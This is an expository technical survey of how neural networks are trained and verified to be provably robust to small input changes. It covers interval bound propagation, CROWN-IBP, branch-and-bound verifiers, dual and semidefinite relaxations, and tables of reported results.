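Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that two verification methods that usually give much tighter bounds than intervals produced far worse results on networks trained with IBP. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with a method called CROWN, and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's convex method. CROWN bounds each uncertain ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and the lower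 line can fall below zero, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. An interval's lower limit stops at zero. Which bound is tighter therefore depends on the weights, and these weights were trained using interval bounds.

Zhang and colleagues also conjectured why IBP beats methods with better bounds. The interval calculation is a ReLU network of the same depth, with two pictures as input (every pixel at its lower limit, and every pixel at its upper limit) and the lower bounds on the margins as output. Training with IBP amounts to training this second network for ordinary accuracy, which standard methods do well. The convex bound corresponds to a more complicated network that is harder to train, and the easiest way to tighten the bound is to shrink the weights. In one small MNIST network trained with the convex method, the second layer's weights began to shrink and verified error began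 to rise as ε passed about 0.2. Under Zhang and colleagues' own method, the weights kept growing.

Avoiding cancellation limits a network, because cancellation is useful. A filter that detects an edge, for example, subtracts one side from the other. The group found that the first-layer filters of its verified networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. This would explain why larger networks helped and why ordinary accuracy fell.

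### What the networks achieved

The group compared IBP with adversarial training and with a faster version of the convex method that Wong, Kolter and two colleagues had published in 2018. Attacks used 200 steps and ten restarts. To measure the verified error, the group used the exact solver, which encodes whether each ReLU is on or off as a whole-number variable and searches over the combinations. If the solver did not finish within ten minutes on an image, the group used a looser method, and counted the image as an error if that also failed to settle it. SVHN, in the table, is a collection of photographed house numbers.

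| Images and ε | Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.59% | 1.34% | no useful bound |
| | Convex | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful bound |
| | Convex | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 15.54% | 42.01% | no useful bound |
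| | Convex | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
| | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.33% | 75.95% | no useful bound |
| | Convex | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial | 6.18% | 29.06% | no useful bound |
| | Convex | 18.10% | 32.41% | 37.96% |
| | IBP | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | no useful bound |
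| | IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

IBP's clearest success is on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Ordinary training produced a network with 0.65% clean error that misclassified 99.63% of the images under attack. IBP raised the clean error by about one percentage point and proved 92% of the test images safe. The convex method was competitive when ε was small but did much worse as ε grew. It was the better method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where Wong and his colleagues reported a verified error of 46.11%. IBP did not match that result even with a much larger network.

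At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP appears to beat adversarial training by more than ten percentage points even under attack, but only among the small networks in this experiment. The paper notes that the best adversarially trained network then known had an error of 52.96% under a 20-step attack, compared with 60.1% for the IBP network under an attack of the same length.

The verified error of 67.96% in the same row also needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote, citing correspondence with Gowal's group, that this network was trained with an extra adversarial term in its loss, which the published recipe omits. Without that term, the verified error was 72.91%. Gowal's paper presents its result as an improvement on 78.22%, but an earlier method from the same group had reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller ε of 7.65/255. On these figures, the plain recipe barely improved on the earlier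 method. Zhang and colleagues later reduced plain IBP's verified error to 70.81% with a longer schedule and a final κ of zero, so the method was better than the 72.91% figure suggests, though its advantage was still smaller than the paper claimed.

The group could claim the first verified result on ImageNet. Its network had 1.8 million hidden units, nearly eight times as many as the group's next largest. That was too many for the exact solver, so the bound comes from intervals alone. With it, the group could prove that about 6% of the validation images were both correctly classified and robust, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The network misclassified 84% of the unaltered images, while a network trained the ordinary way misclassified 49%. The result shows that interval bounds can be computed at this scale, but the classifier is too inaccurate to be useful.

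On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with the convex method. The group could not run the convex method on the largest of its three standard networks, which had 17 million parameters. But IBP needed many passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 passes on 32 cores of Google's specialized TPU chips, although a run about a ninth as long, with much smaller batches of images, reached 71.70%.

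### Earlier uses of interval bounds

Interval arithmetic dates from the 1950s, and Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev had already trained networks with interval bounds in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Abstract interpretation is a technique from the 1970s for analyzing programs by following a whole set of possible values through the code instead of a single one. Mirman and his coauthors tried several shapes for the set, including the box and the zonotope, which can represent some of the dependence between units. They considered the tighter shapes worthwhile, but Gowal and colleagues concluded that they were not. Gowal and colleagues contributed the cross-entropy loss, the merged last layer and the schedule, which seem to have mattered a good deal. On MNIST at 0.3, with networks of similar size, Mirman's group had a verified error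 of 18.0% and the DeepMind group 9.74%, although the first figure rests on only 500 test images. A follow-up by Mirman, Gagandeep Singh and Vechev, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), extended provable training to ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers.

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, May 2018) describes the earlier DeepMind method that reached 73.33%. The method tries to recover information that intervals lose, which in the two-unit network is the link between each unit's value and the inputs it shares with the other unit. For each unit, the method adds to the margin a multiplier times the difference between the unit's value and the value its inputs imply. This difference is zero for any actual input, so the addition does not change the margin. The method then minimizes the new expression over all inputs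 and unit values within their limits, as if they were independent. The result is a valid lower bound on the margin for any choice of multipliers.

With both multipliers at zero, the bound in the example is the interval bound, −0.1. With multipliers of 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, the unit values cancel, leaving 2x₂ − 0.1, which gives the exact answer of 0.1. Multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5 give a bound of 0. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on the multipliers, but finding the best ones means solving an optimization problem for every image at every training step.

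Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network, the verifier, to predict the multipliers. It receives the first network's unit values and the correct label, and outputs a multiplier for each unit. The two networks train together, the first to classify and satisfy the specification, and the verifier to tighten the bound. A poor prediction can loosen the bound but can't make it false. Wong and Kolter's multipliers, by contrast, had to satisfy constraints that a network's approximate output could not be relied on to meet.

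On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the learned verifier gave a verified error of 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's original method. It matched that method's result after six minutes of training instead of five hours, though it ran on a somewhat faster graphics card. On CIFAR-10, it produced what its designers believed to be the first useful bound for any network.

The group also tested a verifier that always outputs zero, which reduces it to plain interval bounds. Verified error rose from 4.44% to 5.00% on MNIST, from 41.52% to 45.92% on SVHN and from 70.79% to 72.21% on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset, where the relative increase was smallest. In October the group dropped the verifier network and used the computation it had required for larger classifiers and longer training. On SVHN the two approaches had nearly the same verified error, 37.56% with the learned verifier and 37.60% with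 IBP.

### CROWN-IBP and steadier training

IBP training remained unreliable because the bounds are so loose at the start that the worst-case loss gives little guidance. Whether a run recovers depends on the network, its random initial weights and the speed of the schedule. Gowal and colleagues suggested that a bound that was tighter but slower to compute could help early in training. Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal and Robert Stanforth, built such a method, CROWN-IBP. Zhang did part of the work as an intern at DeepMind.

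CROWN-IBP makes two passes for each image:

1. The forward pass is ordinary IBP, and gives limits for every unit.
2. The backward pass starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, and rewrites it in terms of the layer before, then the layer before that, until only pixels remain. A ReLU that the limits show to be always on becomes its input, and one that is always off becomes zero. For the rest, the method substitutes a straight line below or above the ReLU, depending on the sign of its weight.

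The rewriting lets shared inputs cancel. In the two-unit example, both ReLUs are always on, so the margin becomes 2x₂ − 0.1 and the bound is exact, at 0.1. The full CROWN method repeats the backward pass for every unit in every layer to get good limits throughout, which takes far too much computation for training large networks. CROWN-IBP uses the limits from the forward pass and goes backward only from the final margins. For a ten-class network, the extra computation is about ten times that of running the network once.

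Training uses a weighted average of the two bounds:

(1 − β) × (interval bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound. Normally β starts at 1 and falls to 0 as ε rises, so training uses the tight bound at first and plain IBP once the weights suit it. Zhang and colleagues plotted the difference between the two bounds during training and found that it was large at first and close to zero by the end. They kept β at 1 throughout training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the convex method had outperformed IBP.

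This helped at every setting tested. The IBP figures here are Gowal's published interval bounds, except at 8/255, where the figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' best plain IBP run.

| Images and ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |

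CROWN-IBP also made training more reliable than IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues trained 18 network designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, using schedules of different lengths, and compared the best, median and worst results so that the comparison wouldn't depend on a few hand-tuned networks. Some IBP runs failed to converge when the schedule was short and the training loss didn't include the ordinary loss. CROWN-IBP gave consistently better results across the schedules.

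The trade-off between clean and verified accuracy also improved. At a verified error of 70% on CIFAR-10, the clean error fell from about 55% to about 45%. The network with the lowest verified error, 66.94%, still misclassified 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 17% for the ordinarily trained network in Gowal's comparison.

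## How can a network be verified if it was not trained for it?

Interval bounds are useful only for networks trained with them in mind, and those networks classify ordinary pictures badly. A verifier that worked on any network would avoid that loss of accuracy. Sumanth Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues gave other reasons for building one in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Engineers often can't rebuild the training procedure of a large production model to suit a verifier. Some specifications also contain a network. For example, researchers may describe changes of lighting with a generative model, a network that produces images, and the verifier then has to handle that model too, however the classifier was trained.

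The paper's term for a network trained without regard to the verifier is verification-agnostic.

### Undecided units

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. When every unit stays on or stays off throughout the perturbation set, the network acts as a single weighted sum. The worst input is then easy to find, because each pixel moves to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its weight.

A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative. The network computes one formula when the unit is on and another when it is off, so each undecided unit can double the number of formulas. A hundred undecided units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ formulas, or about 10³⁰.

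In the two-unit network of the previous section, both units were always on. Here is a network in which both are undecided. Its inputs u and v lie between −1 and 1, and

p = ReLU(u + v)

q = ReLU(u − v)

margin = 2.5 − p − q

The input of each unit ranges from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic assumes p and q can both reach 2 at once, so its lower bound on the margin is −1.5. But p reaches 2 only at u = 1, v = 1, and q only at u = 1, v = −1. When both units are on, p + q = 2u, which is at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, so the network is robust.

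The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as complete if it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample, and incomplete if it may also return "unknown". Interval bounds and CROWN are incomplete, while the exact solver that Gowal and colleagues ran on their trained networks is complete given enough time.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that the leading complete verifiers were versions of one older method, branch and bound, although they came from different research communities. (Most of these researchers were at Oxford, and Kohli was a co-author.) The method works as follows:

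1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set, and an upper bound by running the network on some permitted input.
2. Stop if the lower bound is positive, which is a proof, or if the upper bound is negative, which is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise pick an undecided unit and split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Bound each case, discard any whose lower bound is positive, and split the others again.

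Interval bounds are enough to verify the network with units p and q if the set is split by whether each unit is on or off. If p is off, only q remains, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so this case contains no error. If p is on, q can still be anything from 0 to 2 and the interval bound is still −1.5, so q needs to be split too. The margin is 2.5 − 2u with both units on and 2.5 − (u + v) with p on and q off, and both are at least 0.5. These three cases cover the set, so it contains no error.

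In the worst case, the search visits every combination of on and off units, so success depends on good bounds and a good choice of which unit to split. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, found that this works for small problems but not for image networks, which have thousands of inputs. They introduced a quick-to-compute rule that estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the lower bound.

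Complete verifiers handled only small networks. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), proved properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system ten times the size of any verified before. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), reports that Reluplex can take several hours on a single input of a network with 300 units. Its experiments also suggest that training affects the difficulty of verification at least as much as size does. They gave an exact solver an hour per problem on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. For an ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.05, the solver could only place the error under the worst permitted changes between 53% and 94%, leaving about 41% of the images undecided. It settled every image at twice that ε for a network of the same shape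 trained with Wong and Kolter's convex method.

### The dual bound

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham et al., 2018) presents a method that gives up completeness for speed. It uses multipliers like those the learned verifier in the previous section predicted, but searches for good ones separately for each image.

The two-unit network shows the derivation. Write z₁ and z₂ for the inputs of its two ReLUs. The worst-case margin is then the minimum of

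ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁) − 0.1

subject to two equations, z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, z₁ between 0.1 and 0.5, and z₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. The dual method drops the equations but adds a charge for breaking them:

μ₁ (z₁ − (x₁ − x₂)) + μ₂ (z₂ − (x₁ + x₂))

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ can be any numbers, positive or negative. After collecting the terms that belong to each variable, the minimum is

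D(μ₁, μ₂) = −0.1
 + the minimum over z₁ of [ μ₁z₁ − ReLU(z₁) ]
 + the minimum over z₂ of [ μ₂z₂ + ReLU(z₂) ]
 + the minimum over x₁ of [ −(μ₁ + μ₂)x₁ ]
 + the minimum over x₂ of [ (μ₁ − μ₂)x₂ ]

The single hard problem in four linked variables is now four easy problems. D is still a lower bound for any choice of multipliers, because the penalty terms are zero for every real input. The minimum also covers combinations of values that no real input produces, but including them can only lower it.

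To improve the bound, the method looks at how badly the separate answers disagree. At multipliers (0, 0), the minimum has z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.5. The inputs make no difference there, so take the original picture, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, which implies z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.7. The gaps are 0.2 and −0.2. These gaps are also the slopes of D, so each multiplier should move in proportion to its own gap. Here are the results with a step of 2.5 times the gap:

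| Multipliers | Gaps | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2, −0.2 | −0.1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 |
| (0.75, −0.75) | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.05 |
| (1, −1) | no further gain possible | 0.1 |

The search starts from the interval bound and ends at the exact minimum. Every row is a valid bound, so someone who only wants a proof can stop at 0.05, which is already positive. Unlike an attack, the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak, because D is the minimum of many linear functions of the multipliers and such a function has only one peak.

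A deeper network needs multipliers for every layer. Write zₖ for the inputs of the ReLUs in layer k, xₖ for their outputs, and Wₖ and bₖ for the layer's weights and constants. The dual bound of Dvijotham and colleagues is the minimum of

Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ + the sum over layers of [ μₖ · (zₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + λₖ · (xₖ − ReLU(zₖ)) ]

where each variable stays within limits computed beforehand. Every variable again has a term to itself. The term for a ReLU input, μz − λReLU(z), consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so its minimum is at the lower limit, the upper limit or zero, and the computer compares the three. One evaluation of the bound involves roughly the same arithmetic as a pass forward and back through the network.

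### What the best multipliers can achieve

In the two-unit example, the best multipliers closed the gap, but they don't always, because multipliers can't fully make up for undecided units. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the result of a linear program, a problem made only of weighted sums and inequalities.

The linear program comes from the exact solver's formulation, in which each undecided unit has a switch δ, 0 for off and 1 for on. If the unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output x must satisfy

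x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ uδ,  x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 these leave only x = 0, and with δ = 1 only x = z. Now let δ take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes easy, but the output is free to lie anywhere in a triangle, between the ReLU's bent line and the straight line joining its two ends:

x ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For p and q, with limits of −2 and 2, the upper line is (z + 2)/2. The sum p + q can therefore reach u + 2, which is 3 when u = 1, and the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This is better than the interval bound of −1.5, but it is still negative, so it is not a proof. The dual method also gives −0.5, with a multiplier of one half for each unit, and no other choice of multipliers gives a higher bound.

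### Copies that must agree

Linear programs already have excellent commercial solvers, so the advantage of the dual method has to be speed. An Oxford group, with Dvijotham and Kohli, improved on the dual method in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020). De Palma, Bunel and colleagues then extended the method and built a complete verifier around it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

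The 2018 formula has two sets of multipliers per layer, one for the weighted sums and one for the ReLUs. The decomposition cuts the network into blocks instead, each made of one layer of ReLUs and the weighted sums that follow it. Neighboring blocks share the values zₖ, which one block produces and the next one uses. Each block gets its own copy of them, and the only thing that carries a multiplier is the difference between the copies:

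ρₖ · (the copy in the next block − the copy in this block)

Everything inside a block still has to hold together, with each undecided ReLU confined to its triangle. Once the multipliers are fixed, the blocks no longer depend on one another. Within a block, the units separate as well, and for each undecided unit the computer only has to compare the three corners of its triangle. (The calculation for the two-unit network already had this form, since its multipliers only linked the units to the inputs.)

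With the best multipliers, the decomposition and the 2018 formula give the same bound. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for any set of multipliers in the 2018 formula, using only the μ values in the decomposition gives a bound at least as high, which gives the decomposition an advantage before either search finds the best multipliers. The decomposition also has fewer multipliers to search and can still reach the best bound.

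These steps all use the same operations as running a network, so they suit graphics processors, which do many such calculations in parallel. The verifier could compute up to 45,000 bounds at once. On a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 hidden units, the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than the 2018 dual in the same time. Both took about a thousand times as long as CROWN.

The extra computing time can still be worthwhile inside branch and bound, where a tighter bound settles a case that would otherwise need many more splits. De Palma and colleagues tested this on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per problem. The results for a network with 6,244 units are typical, and the average times count each unsolved problem as an hour.

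| Bounding method | Average time | Cases examined per problem | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN or Wong and Kolter's bound, whichever is better | 3,043 seconds | 736,415 | 84% |
| Commercial solver for the linear program | 1,237 seconds | 2,737 | 17% |
| 2018 dual | 639 seconds | 73,592 | 13% |
| Decomposition, same kind of search | 562 seconds | 74,274 | 12% |
| Decomposition, with a search that also penalizes the squared gaps | 499 seconds | 80,704 | 10% |

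The quick bounds got through the most cases but were so loose that they rarely finished. The commercial solver needed the fewest cases but spent far too long on each, partly because it ran on six processor cores while the dual methods used a graphics card. The difference in performance between the two dual methods, the 2018 dual and the decomposition, is much smaller than the difference between them and either the quick bounds or the commercial solver. On the smallest network, the 2018 dual and the best decomposition search both left 20% of the problems unsolved.

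A better rule for choosing which unit to split made more difference on the deepest network, where it cut the average time from 234 seconds to 32. The complete system was up to 50 times faster than earlier complete verifiers. Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also combines fast bounds on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It took first place in the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

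These tests don't show that the method works on verification-agnostic networks, because all three networks were trained with Wong and Kolter's verifiable training method. De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger networks, but those were trained with another method designed to make proofs easier.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A faster solver helps only if the bound it converges to is tight enough. Salman and colleagues brought interval bounds, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method and the 2018 dual into one framework. All of these methods replace each activation function, taken alone, with a convex region that contains it. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle, so no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the linear program built from these triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to looking directly for a dual of the original problem,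 as Dvijotham and colleagues did, for ReLUs and for most other common activation functions.

They then measured how much the limit matters. Getting the best possible bound meant solving linear programs for the range of every hidden unit and then for the margin, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table below covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Every column after the first shows errors, and the exact solver's figure is what it could prove within its time limit.

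| Training and ε | Found by attack | At most, exact solver | At most, best triangle bound | At most, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Convex verified training, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound showed only that the error was at most 62%, while the exact solver had proved that it was at most 34%. Despite all the computation it required, the triangle bound was only ten percentage points lower than the bound from Wong and Kolter's quick method.

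The group also compared the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the provable ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison used only ten images per dataset, but the pattern was the same across networks of several shapes, including some with random weights.

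The network with units p and q shows where the looseness comes from. At u = 1 and v = 0, both units actually output 1, but their triangles let each rise to 1.5. The linear program doesn't connect the two units, although no input could raise both outputs above 1 at once.

Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They noted that it does not necessarily obstruct verified training, since that works even with the looser interval bounds. But a verifier for existing networks has to overcome it. Branch and bound does so by splitting the problem into cases that settle undecided units, which then no longer need the triangle relaxation.

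Another way is to bound several units together. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), this gives tighter results but takes much longer, so that paper applies it only to a few units chosen by a rule of thumb. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proved that joint bounds, too, remain incomplete however much computation goes into them, unless the verifier divides up the problem or rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

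### Keeping the products between units

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang found a different way past the barrier in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). They described a ReLU with input z and output x by three conditions:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0

The inequalities keep x at or above both 0 and z, and the equation makes x equal to one of them. This formulation is exact and needs no switch, but it contains products of variables, which make the problem hard again.

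The relaxation treats each product as a new variable. It arranges these variables in a square table with a row and a column for every input and unit, plus one of each for the number 1. If the table came from a real input, each entry would be its row's value times its column's value. Enforcing that exactly would be as hard as the original problem, so the relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the row values, when computed from the table's entries, is never negative. Problems with this condition are called semidefinite programs, and a computer can solve them reliably.

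The table has an entry for the product of p and q, so it can record a connection between them that the triangles lose. To see the effect, let s = p + q and d = p − q. The ReLU equations say that p² = p(u + v) and q² = q(u − v). Adding them gives

p² + q² = su + dv

The left side equals (s² + d²)/2. Since u and v are at most 1 in size, the right side is at most |s| + |d|. Rearranged, this is

s²/2 − |s| ≤ |d| − d²/2

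and the right side is never more than 1/2, whatever d is. It follows that s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. These steps remain valid in the relaxation, where |s| stands for the square root of the table's entry for s². The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2.41, or about 0.09. That is positive, so the network is provably robust, and no case was split.

| Method | Largest p + q allowed | Lower bound on the margin |
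|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 |
| Triangles, or the 2018 dual | 3 | −0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| Branch and bound | 2 | 0.5 |

Salman and colleagues pointed out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one unit, and that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method to operations other than ReLU.

Its main drawback was the amount of computation it required. The table's size grows with the square of the number of units n, and standard solvers need memory that grows as n⁴ and time that grows as n⁶. A network with 10,000 units, which is small for an image network, would need about ten petabytes of memory. In practice the method was limited to fully connected networks with about a thousand units.

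### A solver that never stores the table

Dathathri and colleagues, who included Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, found a way to solve the same relaxation with memory proportional to n. They again used multipliers, this time on the quadratic conditions. For any fixed multipliers, the violation of the specification and the weighted conditions add up to a quadratic expression in the unit values. The largest value of this expression is an upper bound on the largest violation, so they needed to find it.

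Rescale the variables so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let v be the list consisting of the number 1 followed by all N of them. The expression is then

c + ½ vᵀMv

where the multipliers determine the number c and the table of coefficients M. The largest eigenvalue of M is the highest value that vᵀMv can reach when the squares of v's entries add up to 1. Here they add up to at most N + 1, so

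largest violation ≤ c + ½ (N + 1) × (largest eigenvalue of M)

This holds for any nonnegative multipliers. As with the 2018 dual, the search can stop at any time with a valid bound. An extra set of multipliers, one for each entry of v, lets the solver tighten the bound further and makes the search smoother.

Finding an eigenvalue would normally require the whole table. The solver uses the Lanczos method, which only multiplies M by a series of vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and backward pass through the network. An estimate takes a fraction of a second. But a Lanczos estimate may be slightly too low, which would make the proof invalid, so the solver does one exact calculation at the end, which takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network.

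The core of the code is about 100 lines long. DeepMind released it in jax_verify, an open-source library of verification methods written in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing. The library also includes interval bounds and several linear relaxations.

### How much it could prove

The group tested the solver on networks of three sizes. The fully connected ones had about 1,000 units. The smaller convolutional design had about 10,000 units and 200,000 parameters, and the larger one had about 20,000 units and two million parameters. Each row of the table uses 500 test images. "Mixed" training gives equal weight to ordinary and adversarial images, and the linear program is the one built from triangles.

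| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified, linear program | Verified, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | Fully connected, ordinary training | 98.0% | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Fully connected, adversarial training | 98.4% | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Smaller convolutional, adversarial training | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
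| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Smaller convolutional, mixed training | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Larger convolutional, adversarial training | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

On the convolutional MNIST network, the linear program proved almost none of the images safe, while the semidefinite relaxation proved 88% safe. Attacks succeeded on about 5%, leaving about 7% undecided. The network was therefore robust on most images, which testing had not established, and the earlier verifiers had failed because their bounds were loose.

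On one graphics card, a verification problem took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to three hours for a convolutional one, although most problems took less time.

The solver also handled a specification for the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit. The specification required that small changes to those numbers not move the image too far from the original. The semidefinite method could verify changes about 50 times as large as interval bounds could, and its results closely matched those of attacks over a wide range.

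Networks trained for verification could still be verified on more images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP's verified accuracy was 54%, while the best result that Dathathri and colleagues reported was 47.8%, on a network trained adversarially against changes about twice that size. But their larger convolutional network classified 80% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with about 70% for the IBP network in Gowal's comparison. The gap in verified accuracy was wider for larger changes. On MNIST at 0.3, the semidefinite method verified 43% of the images, compared with 93% for CROWN-IBP, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it verified 18%, compared with 33%. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ in design and the 43% and 18% figures come from only 100 images each.

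To find out why some images remained undecided, the group tested ten MNIST images on a network small enough for a standard solver. Their own solver's bounds were worse than the exact solution of the semidefinite relaxation by 0.10 on average, while that exact solution was 0.80 from the value found by an attack. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation, or possibly from weak attacks. Better starting limits for the hidden units helped considerably. On the fully connected network with adversarial training, replacing interval limits with CROWN's raised verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%.

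Network size remained the main obstacle to verification, even though memory no longer was. On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy was 13 percentage points for the smaller convolutional network and 31 for the larger one. In preliminary tests, the gap widened further as networks grew. The larger network had only about one-ninetieth as many units as the ImageNet network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with interval bounds.

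## Could the group verify more than small pixel changes?

Nearly all the proofs described so far show that a classifier's label stays the same when pixels change slightly. This requirement is easy to handle in the general form F ≤ 0, because F is only a weighted sum of the scores. Other requirements involve squaring the outputs, multiplying them together or turning them into probabilities, and each of these operations needs its own relaxation.

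### Energy, distant labels and sums of digits

Qin and colleagues worked out relaxations for three such requirements. In each case they bounded the network's outputs, enclosed the curved parts of F in a convex region and computed the largest value F could take there. If that value is below zero, the network is proven to meet the requirement.

Their first network models a pendulum with friction. Given the pendulum's height h, horizontal position and angular velocity ω, it predicts the same three quantities a tenth of a second later. A pendulum of mass m and length r has energy

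E = mgh + ½mr²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction only removes energy, so the requirement is

F = E(predicted state) − E(current state) ≤ 0

The squares need relaxing, so the method gives ω² its own variable, which may lie anywhere between the curve of ω² and the straight line joining the curve's two ends. If ω lies between 1 and 3, for example, that line is 4ω − 3. The full method also covers products of different quantities and requires the table of products to be positive semidefinite, the condition introduced in the previous section. This condition helped little here, adding 0.9% of the test states for small changes and 4.8% for larger ones.

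The network has only 120 parameters, so Qin and colleagues could compare the relaxation with a brute-force search over a grid of 239,000 points. When the position could change by about a centimeter and the angular velocity by 0.2 radians per second, the relaxation proved the requirement for 70.00% of the test states, while the search found no violation for 73.98%. For changes three times as large, the paper reports that the relaxation verified 64.16% of the states and that the gap between the two methods was 22.05 percentage points. These two figures can't both be right, because they imply that the search found no violation for more states under large changes than under small ones.

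This network had been trained with a penalty for energy errors. A second network, trained only to predict the next state, had a lower prediction error (0.054, compared with 0.072) but a verified share of just 34.53%. Qin and colleagues then fed each network its own predictions for 200 steps. The first predicted a pendulum that stayed close to the simulated one and came to rest, while the second predicted one that never stopped swinging. Ordinary testing would have favored the second network. The comparison is the paper's best evidence that verification can reveal something useful about a model, although it rests on one pair of networks and one trajectory. Simply measuring the energy of the predictions on the test data might have exposed the same fault.

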